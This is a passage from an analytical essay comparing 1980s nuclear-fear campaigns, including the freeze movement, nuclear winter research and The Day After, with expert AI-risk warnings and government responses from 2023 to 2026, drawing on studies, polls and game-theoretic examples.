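These games are weak evidence about how states would act. Players suffer no real harm if the game's world ends, the rules set out how a team can win, and nobody can punish cheating on the last turn. The players, mostly from the United States and Europe, had to guess how Chinese leaders would act. The three facilitators helped design the game, ruled on the moves and then wrote up what they remembered, with completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The players' refusal to wait is still striking, because waiting would not have harmed them outside the game either.

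Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Participants raced in pairs for at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but it raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

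Participants chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. But in an analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by roughly 80 to 90 percent. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, although the strength of that pattern depended on what else the researchers controlled for.

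The researchers had planned to test the effects of danger and of attitudes to risk, and found neither effect. They looked only afterwards for the effects of the opponent's moves and of falling behind, so those results need repeating. The setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hit both sides. Participants had only losing to fear from a reckless opponent, so the experiment can't show that governments would ignore a shared danger. The influence of the opponent's last move fits Plous's 1987 finding that disarmament initiatives can draw cooperation.

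## Fear of nuclear war in the 1980s and superpower arms control

A nuclear war would have ruined both superpowers, so the 1980s are a better test than a laboratory race of how governments respond to a shared danger. In the early 1980s, activists, scientists and a television network tried to make Americans more aware of the danger. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of nuclear missiles. Americans had feared nuclear war long before they heard the warnings, and the Soviet Union made most of the concessions, so the warnings may not explain the agreement.

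### How the freeze movement put pressure on Reagan

In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, urged peace groups to unite behind a nuclear freeze, under which both superpowers would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The idea spread quickly, according to the historian Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. Nearly a million people rallied in New York in June 1982. That autumn the freeze won in nine of the ten states that voted on it. Including local ballots, the votes covered about a third of the electorate. Five polls in 1983 found average support of 72 percent, almost the same as in 1982.

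The movement probably didn't create this opinion. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies and found that Americans' beliefs about nuclear war had changed very little since 1945. The main exception was that about 70 percent now rated their own chances of survival as poor, up from about 40 percent in the 1950s. Most people wanted a mutual freeze but not a unilateral one. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) cites 1982 polls in which up to eight in ten supported a freeze and as many suspected that the Soviet Union would not honour it. Because people were afraid of holding back alone, Reagan was free to argue that the country had to arm first and negotiate later.

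Some of them accepted that argument. In a TIME poll taken shortly after Reagan promoted the MX missile on television, 59 percent of Americans thought the country had enough nuclear weapons, down from 71 percent in October.

The movement did make it politically riskier to ignore the public. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that the White House saw the freeze as a threat to funding for new weapons and possibly to Reagan's re-election. McFarlane chaired a group of officials who campaigned against the freeze. Reagan said that foreign agents had helped to instigate the movement, although the FBI found no evidence that the Soviets directed it. But in April 1982, a month after two senators announced a freeze resolution, he began to say that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983,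 the Senate rejected one, and the two governments never negotiated a freeze.

Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, credits the freeze movement with the narrower effect of getting arms talks started sooner. Reagan's officials had wanted to modernise the nuclear arsenal first, but pressure from the movement led them to begin negotiating with the Soviets and hurry to prepare proposals of their own. Knopf found a similar pattern in the 1950s. President Eisenhower preferred his own ideas, such as Atoms for Peace, but protests against radioactive fallout pushed a halt to nuclear testing to the top of the agenda. Once serious negotiations began, protesters had little influence over the terms.

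In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, Knopf (1998) analysed American decisions to enter strategic arms talks during the Cold War and found that protest was a significant source of them. Knopf took part in the freeze movement before studying it, but his conclusion also rests on other cases. Tension between the superpowers could produce both, so his case studies of what officials had planned to do are more persuasive than the correlation between protests and talks.

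### Nuclear winter and the value of striking first

In 1982 the atmospheric scientists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from burning cities, forests and oil fields could cut the midday sunlight reaching the ground by at least half. They were writing for a special issue of the journal *Ambio* on the effects of nuclear war. Brian Martin, in *Nuclear winter*, links the project to the revival of the peace movement, so public fear of nuclear war encouraged research that gave people another reason to fear it.

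The astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues developed the idea further. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, recounts how Sagan hired a public relations firm and announced the results in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, on 30 October 1983, weeks before *Science* published them. In the team's baseline case, a 5,000-megaton war reduced sunlight to a few percent of normal and surface temperatures to −25°C, killing crops and livestock.

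The nuclear winter finding mattered to strategy because it made a first strike less attractive. A country that destroyed most of its rival's missiles on the ground might escape most of the retaliation, but it could not escape the smoke from its own attack. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* reports the team's conclusion that the whole world would suffer even if one side disarmed the other in a surprise attack.

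An example with invented numbers illustrates how nuclear winter changes the payoffs. Suppose a state in a crisis thinks its rival is about to attack with probability *p*. If it strikes first, it loses 40, because some of the rival's weapons survive. If it waits, it loses 100 if the rival attacks and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is 100*p*. Striking first is better when *p* is above 40 percent. Now suppose nuclear winter adds a loss of 50, whichever side starts the war. The loss from striking first rises to 90 and the expected loss from waiting to 150*p*, so the threshold rises to 60 percent. If nuclear winter instead adds a loss of 500, the threshold is 90 percent.

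Nuclear winter therefore gives a nervous government more reason to wait, unless it is certain that an attack is coming. In that case the winter will come anyway, and striking first still reduces the other damage.

The calculation is also about using weapons rather than building them, but Sagan tried to extend the argument to the size of arsenals. According to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a sceptical account, he wanted the world to cut its stock to fewer than 1,000 weapons, a level below which he thought nuclear winter very unlikely. Others drew different lessons from the same science. The Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter* describes a 1985 study of what the theory meant for civil defence, strategy and the choice of targets. A government could respond by aiming at fewer cities instead of scrapping warheads. In March 1985, Defense Secretary Caspar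 Weinberger told Congress that the possibility of nuclear winter supported the administration's existing policies, including missile defence.

Knopf distinguishes factual learning, which is finding out what nuclear weapons would do, from inferential learning, which is deciding what policy follows. Two people may learn the same facts, and one may conclude that the weapons must be eliminated while the other concludes that their own side needs better ones.

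Reagan seems to have taken the science seriously. In February 1985 he told the *New York Times* that a nuclear war might have no victor, and compared the predicted winter to the summer snow that had followed a great volcanic eruption. The CIA's December 1984 assessment, *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter*, reported that analysts knew what Soviet leaders said in public about the theory but not what they privately thought. Rubinson (2014), in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, argues that historians have been too quick to dismiss the theory's political influence, since it resonated in the Soviet Union as well as in the United States. Gorbachev said in 2000 that the models had been a great stimulus to act, but he said this long after the event and didn't identify a decision they had changed.

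In 1986 the scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued in *Foreign Affairs* that nuclear war would cause much milder cooling than Sagan's team had predicted, and in 1990 the team scaled back its own estimates. According to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024), research largely died down after the Cold War and revived in the 2000s because of concern about India and Pakistan. The dispute weakened Sagan's case for a specific threshold and gave officials who disliked his conclusions a reason to wait for better science. The superpowers still negotiated, which suggests that the talks did not depend on the theory.

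### What *The Day After* changed in its viewers

On 20 November 1983, three weeks after Sagan's article, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, an ABC television film about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest. Supporters of the freeze organised viewing parties. In a White House memo before the broadcast, Hopkins (1983) predicted that the film could significantly affect public opinion. Because researchers had time to prepare, the film is one of the most closely studied attempts to frighten the public.

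For *Before and After "The Day After"*, Adams and others (1984) telephoned a national sample on the evening *The Day After* was broadcast, reaching 510 people before it and 418 after. They found no shift in support for a freeze, in opposition to unilateral disarmament, or in beliefs about how likely or severe a nuclear war would be. But the share of people who refused to name either Reagan or his rival Walter Mondale as likelier to preside over a nuclear war rose from about 47 to 58 percent. The published version, *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), describes this as a "rally-round-the-flag" effect that helped Reagan.

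Samples of this size could easily miss a shift of five percentage points, and people interviewed that night had little time to think. But Fiske lists more than a dozen later studies, including one by Cross and Saxe (1984) of 435 people in the Boston area, and none found an effect on people's preferences about nuclear policy either. Their samples ranged from single classrooms to the whole country, and the interviews took place from minutes to months after the broadcast. People did think about nuclear war more often, whether or not they had watched, but this faded within several weeks.

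Nelson and Slem (1984), in *Attitudes about Arms Control and Effects of "The Day After"*, surveyed 370 students eight days before the film aired and ten days after. Only those who watched it became significantly more anxious about nuclear war and more convinced of its harmful effects. Neither group's attitude to arms control changed significantly. Nelson and Slem explain that this attitude also depended on students' views of Soviet intentions and of the importance of nuclear superiority, which the film didn't change. In payoff terms, the film raised the perceived harm of a war but left viewers just as worried about trusting the Soviet Union and falling behind it.

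Researchers disagree about whether the fear made people feel powerless. Fiske found no consistent effect on their sense that they could influence events. *Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards, and found that this sense had weakened. People also felt more passive about nuclear war and were less keen to survive one. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to do something about it, especially if they had watched the film. Few seem to have followed through. Fiske reports that people contacted antinuclear groups mainly for information.

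Miller and Quarles (1984), in *Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting*, interviewed 92 adults in Knoxville, Tennessee, before the broadcast and 232 after it. They concluded that watching the film led people to name nuclear issues as a primary concern, but did not change how important they considered nuclear war compared with inflation, unemployment, crime or American military involvement abroad.

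A real confrontation may have raised fear of nuclear war more than the film did. Powell cites polls for *Time* that repeated the same question through 1983. The share of people who worried "a lot" about nuclear war rose from 51 percent in June to 59 percent in late September and 60 percent in early December. Most of the rise came after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September and before the film and Sagan's article. Even in December, 52 percent named an economic issue as the country's top concern, while 18 percent named a nuclear one.

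The administration also tried to influence how viewers interpreted the film. *A chance for a propaganda coup* (Hänni, 2016) describes how officials avoided attacking the film in public and worked with conservative groups to use it in support of deterrence and arms control talks. Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC as soon as the film ended. He said that nuclear war was unacceptable and that American policy was already based on that fact, so viewers whom the film had made more afraid could conclude that Reagan was right.

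### What Reagan did with his fear

Reagan saw the film on 10 October, before the public did. Mental Floss' *When The Day After Terrorized 100 Million Viewers* quotes his diary entry saying that it left him "greatly depressed." He concluded that the United States had to do all it could "to have a deterrent and to see there is never a nuclear war." This was factual learning without a change of policy. Overpeck adds that Reagan later ordered faster work on his Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield, and kept deploying new missiles in Europe.

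Craig (2023) argues that the film helped cause what historians call the "Reagan reversal," Reagan's turn from confrontation toward negotiation. Powell repeats a popular story that, after negotiating with Gorbachev, Reagan sent the director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram saying the film had played a part, but Meyer said in 2010 that the telegram was a myth.

In early November NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which it practised the release of nuclear weapons. The Week's *The Soviet War Scare of 1983* reports that Soviet forces almost mistook it for a real attack, and that this weighed on Reagan's conscience when he learned of it. Historians still dispute how alarmed Moscow was and when Reagan found out. Around the time of the exercise, officials briefed him on the American nuclear war plans and told him that even a "winnable" war would kill at least 60 million people. In his diary on 18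 November he called the Soviets "paranoid about being attacked" and wrote that someone ought to tell them that nobody in Washington intended to attack. This change in his view of the Soviets called for reassuring them, which fear of nuclear weapons alone had not.

On 16 January 1984 Reagan gave a conciliatory speech about the two countries' common interests, and imagined an ordinary Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, getting on well with an American one. The political scientist Beth Fischer dates the reversal to this speech and points out that Gorbachev did not take power until March 1985, so Reagan can't have been responding to him. Several other explanations remain. Reagan himself said that he could now negotiate because America had recovered its strength. He was also about to run for re-election, and he had publicly rejected the idea of a winnable nuclear war as early as April 1982. Shultz's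 memoirs, which Wittner quotes, record Reagan saying in autumn 1983 that if arms control remained an issue, he might go to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. The remark suggests that political pressure and his own dislike of the weapons were both pushing him toward negotiation.

American behaviour changed much less than Reagan's language did. The new missiles arrived in West Germany in November 1983, the Soviets walked out of the talks on medium-range weapons, and negotiations did not resume until March 1985.

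### Why the Soviet Union accepted the 1987 treaty

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985 and jointly declared that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, as Reagan had been saying since 1982. Neither government gave up any weapons at the meeting.

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in April 1986 showed Soviet leaders on a small scale what radiation could do. In a televised address that May, Gorbachev compared the accident to nuclear war and extended a halt to Soviet nuclear tests. Chernobyl may have strengthened his resolve, but he was already pursuing disarmament before the accident. The halt had begun in August 1985, and in January 1986 he had proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987, so one-sided restraint did not lead to cooperation in this case.

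At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed eliminating their nuclear arsenals but could not agree on limits to Reagan's missile shield. The following February, Gorbachev stopped insisting on settling that dispute before dealing with medium-range missiles. In December 1987 the two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 inspectors had watched the Soviet Union destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

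One explanation for Gorbachev's concessions is that the Soviet Union could not afford to keep competing. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth have made the fullest case that economic decline forced it to retreat from the Cold War. Gorbachev made a similar argument to colleagues a week before Reykjavik. His aide Anatoly Chernyaev recorded him saying that they would lose another round of the arms race because the country was already at the limit of its capabilities. In payoff terms, a mutual race had become worse for Moscow, whether or not anyone feared catastrophe more. But the treaty itself saved little because the Soviet Union had already paid for the missiles it scrapped, and economic strain doesn't explain why earlier leaders had refused similar terms.

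Supporters of Reagan's military build-up point to the American missiles in Europe. In 1981 Reagan offered the "zero option," under which the United States would cancel its planned missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped those it already had. Moscow refused while the American missiles were only planned, but agreed after they were deployed in West Germany, within minutes of Soviet territory. The build-up thus gave Moscow something to gain from a deal. But Andropov and his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, faced the same missiles and did not accept the offer.

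The change of leader therefore matters a great deal, and so does the source of Gorbachev's beliefs. Wittner calls him a convert of the disarmament movement. Gorbachev often met Western activists, and in 1988 he said that his "new thinking" had absorbed the conclusions of scientists, physicians and antiwar organisations. Wittner also credits activists' advice for several of his decisions, including the halt to testing and the removal of medium-range missiles. A Soviet leader courting Western opinion had reason to flatter the movement, so Gorbachev's 1988 statement is weaker evidence than his early concessions. He may have made those concessions because he wanted disarmament for its own sake, or because he badly needed relief from the arms race.

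Protest also influenced the American position. Wittner argued at a Wilson Center event that public opposition led Reagan and his advisers to favour the zero option. The timing suggests that European protesters mattered more than the freeze campaign, because according to *The SDI*, a study of missile defence and the American antinuclear movement, the White House worried mainly about European protests until the end of 1981. Many officials expected Moscow to refuse the offer, which made it a low-risk way to answer the protesters. When Gorbachev accepted its main terms six years later, Reagan could hardly reject his own proposal. But the marchers in West Germany had wanted to keep the American missiles out, and if they had succeeded in 1983, the United States would have had far less to trade.

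## Expert warnings about AI, 2023 to 2025

The warnings about AI between 2023 and 2025 came mainly as open letters, unlike the nuclear freeze, a mass movement that won votes in nine American states. Many of the people who signed the letters were building the technology or had helped to invent it. Signatories called for a six-month pause in March 2023, warned of human extinction in May 2023, and demanded a ban on superintelligence in October 2025. Several governments set up safety institutions after the 2023 warnings. In 2025 the United States, home to many of the leading developers, adopted a policy of AI dominance instead.

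### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors." If the laboratories couldn't arrange this quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public funding for safety research.

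They described the laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race," meaning a race between companies. Their letter names no country. It also doesn't explain what a government should do if it stops its own companies while a rival government lets others continue, the outcome Jervis thought states fear most.

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by the time Fortune (2023) covered it that month, and the total eventually passed 31,000. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, Elon Musk, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Silicon Valley did not heed the letter's call to pause (Semafor, *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”*, 2025).

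Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement urging the world to treat the danger that AI could wipe out humanity as "a global priority," like pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it at its release, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among them, along with Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and AI professors from Chinese universities. Meta's leaders did not sign.

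The sentence included no request that anyone stop doing anything, which probably made it easier for executives to sign. In payoff terms, it was only an attempt to raise perceived harm. Each government had to work out what the danger implied for its own policy.

### How Britain and the United States responded

The clearest case of a warning reaching a head of government is in Britain. On 24 May 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The same day, Panickssery (2023) pointed to the government's account of the meeting in *Rishi Sunak mentions "existential threats" in talk with OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic CEOs*. Six days after the meeting, the three companies' leaders signed the extinction statement.

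Sunak responded that he was "looking very carefully" at the risk (STV News, *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*). He was more guarded at London Tech Week, where he appeared with DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who was also a government adviser. Asked whether he believed in an existential risk, Sunak talked about jobs and misuse before mentioning risks that "some would call existential" (The Independent, *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*).

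In October, Sunak (2023) quoted the statement in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* and argued that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers were warning about their own technology. He announced an AI Safety Institute to examine and test new models, so that companies would no longer be "marking their own homework."

This comes close to showing that a warning changed what a government did. However, Sunak had discussed existential threats with the executives before they signed the statement, so those private talks may have mattered more than the public campaign. He also hoped to make Britain a centre for AI safety and told his audience that leading in safe AI would attract jobs and investment.

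Britain did not slow AI development either. Sunak said that the answer was "not to rush to regulate" and that extinction was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over." In the same speech he promised almost £1 billion for a supercomputer. His government studied the danger while trying to speed up the country's AI industry.

The evidence for the United States is weaker. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required leading developers to share safety test results with the government and told officials to write testing standards and guidance on labelling AI-generated content. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development*, interviewed Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, about what had alarmed the president. Reed mentioned fake images of Biden and his dog, software that could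 clone a voice from three seconds of speech, and a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine.

Biden also thought the government had acted too late on social media, and labour and civil rights groups were pressing him about harms that AI was already causing. Boak and O'Brien mention neither open letter in their account. Klare (2023), in *Biden Issues Executive Order on AI Safety*, presents the order as a response to growing public anxiety and notes that it followed the release of ChatGPT and similar programs. Seeing for himself what AI could do may have worried Biden more than any statement by experts.

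### The Bletchley Declaration

Sunak's stated purpose for his November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park closely resembled the theory that changed perceptions lead to cooperation. He said countries did not share an understanding of the risks and could not hope to work together on them without one. He invited China despite calls to exclude it.

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional," and mentioned problems of control as well as misuse. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the dangers, but left each country to choose its own policies, and no government accepted a limit on what its companies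 could build.

A declaration like this could help with the Perceptual Dilemma that Plous described, in which each side underestimates the other's wish for restraint. Washington and Beijing could now each see that the other had signed a text containing the word "catastrophic." But signing required no sacrifice, so a government that privately dismissed the danger could have signed too.

The summit did lead to more institutions. Britain commissioned Bengio to lead a report on the state of the science, which a UK Parliament statement describes as a way to build shared understanding. The United States created its own safety institute, and at a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, several governments agreed to connect their institutes in an international network. These bodies can tell leaders more about the danger and may make a later agreement easier to check, since inspectors need tests that both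 sides trust.

### The reversal of 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, as the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025) reports. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." The new order uses the word "safe" only when citing the title of Biden's order. Trump also directed officials to identify all agency actions taken under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind any that hindered the new policy.

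The third summit took place in Paris in February 2025. Its French hosts had already moved the emphasis from safety to adoption, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," and said he was there to talk about opportunity (GZERO Media, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, 2025).

Dozens of countries, including China, signed the Paris AI summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The government denied that it was following the United States. The philosopher John Tasioulas, quoted in the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global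 AI governance*, thought Britain refused partly to align with the United States and partly because it already preferred lighter regulation than the EU's.

Britain's refusal to sign the declaration is poor evidence that fear of AI had fallen. The declaration was mostly about inclusion, sustainability and trust, so a government worried about catastrophe might have refused because it found the text too weak. The American case is clearer, because Trump and Vance both said what they wanted instead.

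### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done "safely and controllably." The statement has a narrower target than the institute's 2023 letter but makes a stronger demand, setting conditions for lifting the prohibition instead of the letter's six-month minimum. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who signed both, said the proposal was not really a ban and merely required adequate safety measures.

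More than 700 people had signed the call to prohibit superintelligence when it launched, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). Tens of thousands followed. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) shows that the organisers recruited well beyond computer science. Signatories included Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and Prince Harry. Hardin names no head of a leading AI company. Executives who called preventing extinction a priority in 2023 were apparently less willing to support a prohibition that would apply to them.

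Bannon's signature mattered because the president can less easily dismiss a warning from his own side as a partisan attack. It didn't change American policy. Critics quickly objected that a rival could continue development. Roussel and colleagues quote a commentator at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organisation, who wrote that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China." He pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion in investment. The signatories had not specified whether the United States should stop alone.

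### What Americans think and how much they care

Public concern continued after American policy changed. The 2023 figures below come from YouGov and Reuters/Ipsos polls that Roussel and colleagues cite, and the 2025 figure from a poll the Future of Life Institute released with its statement. The recent figures come from the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and an Associated Press-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders (2026) describe in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

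| Poll of Americans | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concern about AI causing human extinction | 43% at least somewhat concerned |
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | Whether AI threatens humanity's future | 61% yes |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Whether superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable | 64% yes |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
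| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows AI development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The increase from 43 to 73 percent does not necessarily show a rise in existential fear, because the questions differ. More people will agree that AI "could potentially threaten" survival than will worry about it causing extinction. Roussel and colleagues also treat the Reuters/Ipsos poll as corroborating the 2025 result, although it asked a different question more than two years earlier. The Future of Life Institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence." His figure seems to include everyone in the poll except the 5 percent who supported the status quo of unregulated development, but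 not supporting that status quo is different from opposing a race.

On one question that Quinnipiac repeated, opinion barely changed between March and September 2026. In September, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Between the two polls, Americans had heard a good deal about rogue AI agents, and some had heard AI executives call for a slowdown. The question was about daily life, so beliefs about catastrophe may have changed, but the result resembles Fiske's finding that public beliefs barely changed over decades of nuclear warnings.

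More Americans want to slow AI development than to stop it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47 percent preferred that American companies slow their development of powerful AI, while 30 percent thought the companies should stop until someone can evaluate its safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a similar preference.

These answers are weaker evidence of what people would accept if China kept racing. About eight in ten respondents to the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. But they rated each aim separately and didn't have to choose between them. As with the nuclear freeze, people may support a mutual limit without supporting unilateral restraint.

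People who worry about AI may also worry about something other than losing control of it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing harm. AP-NORC respondents were about as keen to protect workers as to keep AI under human control. A government can respond to these concerns by punishing misuse or protecting jobs while still trying to build the most powerful AI first.

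Officials also judge how much an issue matters to voters. For Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior congressional staff named the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in that November's midterm elections. Only 6 percent picked AI or data centres, while 93 percent picked inflation and the cost of living. Democratic and Republican staff answered almost identically on both issues. They may have judged voters correctly, because economic issues led by a wide margin when registered voters named the one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss in the Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026).

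Some evidence suggests that officials underestimate the issue. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* describes polling by Blue Rose Research in which AI mattered more to voters than guns, climate change or abortion. Both results could be right, because AI could outrank all three and still come far behind the price of food. But the Blue Rose voters saw AI partly as an economic threat, and ignoring the risk of extinction probably won't hurt a member of Congress at the next election.

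### Whether fear is driving state policy

Roussel and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the events of 2023, arguing that expert warnings "triggered rapid political action" and that the progression from alarm to new institutions shows that the perceived cost of losing control is "a concrete driver of state policy." Anthony Aguirre, one of the seven authors, is executive director of the Future of Life Institute, which organised two of the three campaigns.

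The paper's history stops with the Seoul summit of May 2024, although the paper was published in May 2026, so it leaves out the revocation of Biden's order and the Paris summit. American policy reversed in January 2025, and the obvious difference was that the country had a new president. Public fear does not easily explain the reversal, because polls from before and after it show majorities worried about AI or in favour of restraint.

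The claim partly holds if the fear that matters is the leader's. Sunak was worried and created an institute, Biden was worried and signed an order, and Trump saw safety rules as an obstacle and removed them. This fits the theory well, but it undermines the paper's suggestion that perceived harm is rising and bringing a moratorium closer, because one election replaced a leader who wanted urgent action on safety with one who wanted dominance.

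Biden had also acted by executive order, which his successor could revoke without Congress. Boak and O'Brien reported at the time that Congress was still in the early stages of debating safeguards. A law would have been harder to reverse, but passing one would have required many legislators to care about the issue, and their staff didn't think voters were demanding action. The freeze movement had given Reagan's officials reason to worry about his re-election, but AI campaigners had not yet put a president under similar electoral pressure.

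In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state either pauses or races, so a state that shares test results and opens an institute but keeps building is racing. By that definition, even the actions of 2023 were not restraint. The evidence is therefore consistent with a rise in perceived harm that stayed below the threshold for a pause, and also with leaders who wanted safer AI and never considered stopping.

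### Whether warnings make AI more tempting

A warning that AI could overpower humanity also implies that AI will be extraordinarily powerful. Governments may conclude, as Aschenbrenner did in 2024, that a state needs this power before its rival gets it. On this view, campaigners who try to make AI seem more harmful also make it seem more beneficial, and could leave the race as intense as before.

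In the worked example, the game becomes a Stag Hunt only when perceived harm (*h*) is more than twice the perceived benefit (*b*). Suppose a campaign raises *h* from 15 to 25. If *b* stays at 10, the game becomes a Stag Hunt and the two states can make a deal. If the campaign also raises *b* to 13, they remain in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though everyone is more frightened.

The campaign might instead raise *L*, the loss from falling behind. If *h* is 25 and *b* is 10, raising *L* from 4 to 8 leaves the states in a Stag Hunt, but each must now be about 77 percent sure that the other will hold back, up from 40 percent, for holding back to be its better choice.

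In his October speech, Sunak quoted the extinction warning and promised new computing power within minutes of each other. This shows that a leader can hear both messages at once, but not that the warning caused the spending. He called himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology, and he had economic reasons to invest in AI anyway.

The American evidence gives the objection little support. Trump's order justified dominance on grounds of prosperity, competitiveness and national security, and didn't mention superintelligence. By 2025 companies had spent years advertising what AI could do, and millions of people had tried it, so governments hardly needed scientists' warnings to learn that it was valuable. The warnings could still have persuaded some officials that winning would be decisive, but only internal papers could show whether they did.

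The organisers of the 2025 statement seem to have anticipated the problem. They began by acknowledging that AI tools could bring "unprecedented health and prosperity," and Aguirre contrasted these tools with the smarter-than-human systems that companies were racing to build. If leaders believe they can have new medicines without superintelligence, they see less to gain from building it, and in the worked example a reduction in that benefit was enough to make a deal possible. But the promise of better medicines would not reassure a government that expects its rival to use superintelligence as a weapon.

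## The 2026 call to slow AI and the Trump–Xi summits

In 2026 President Trump, who had made AI dominance American policy, met China's leader, Xi Jinping, three times and agreed to hold talks on the dangers of AI. During the same months, the heads of leading American AI companies began asking for a slowdown. The two governments were already planning the talks before most of these appeals appeared.

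### Warnings from April to September

In April Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was unusually good at hacking. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was a real advance in exploiting software flaws, but perhaps not in finding them.

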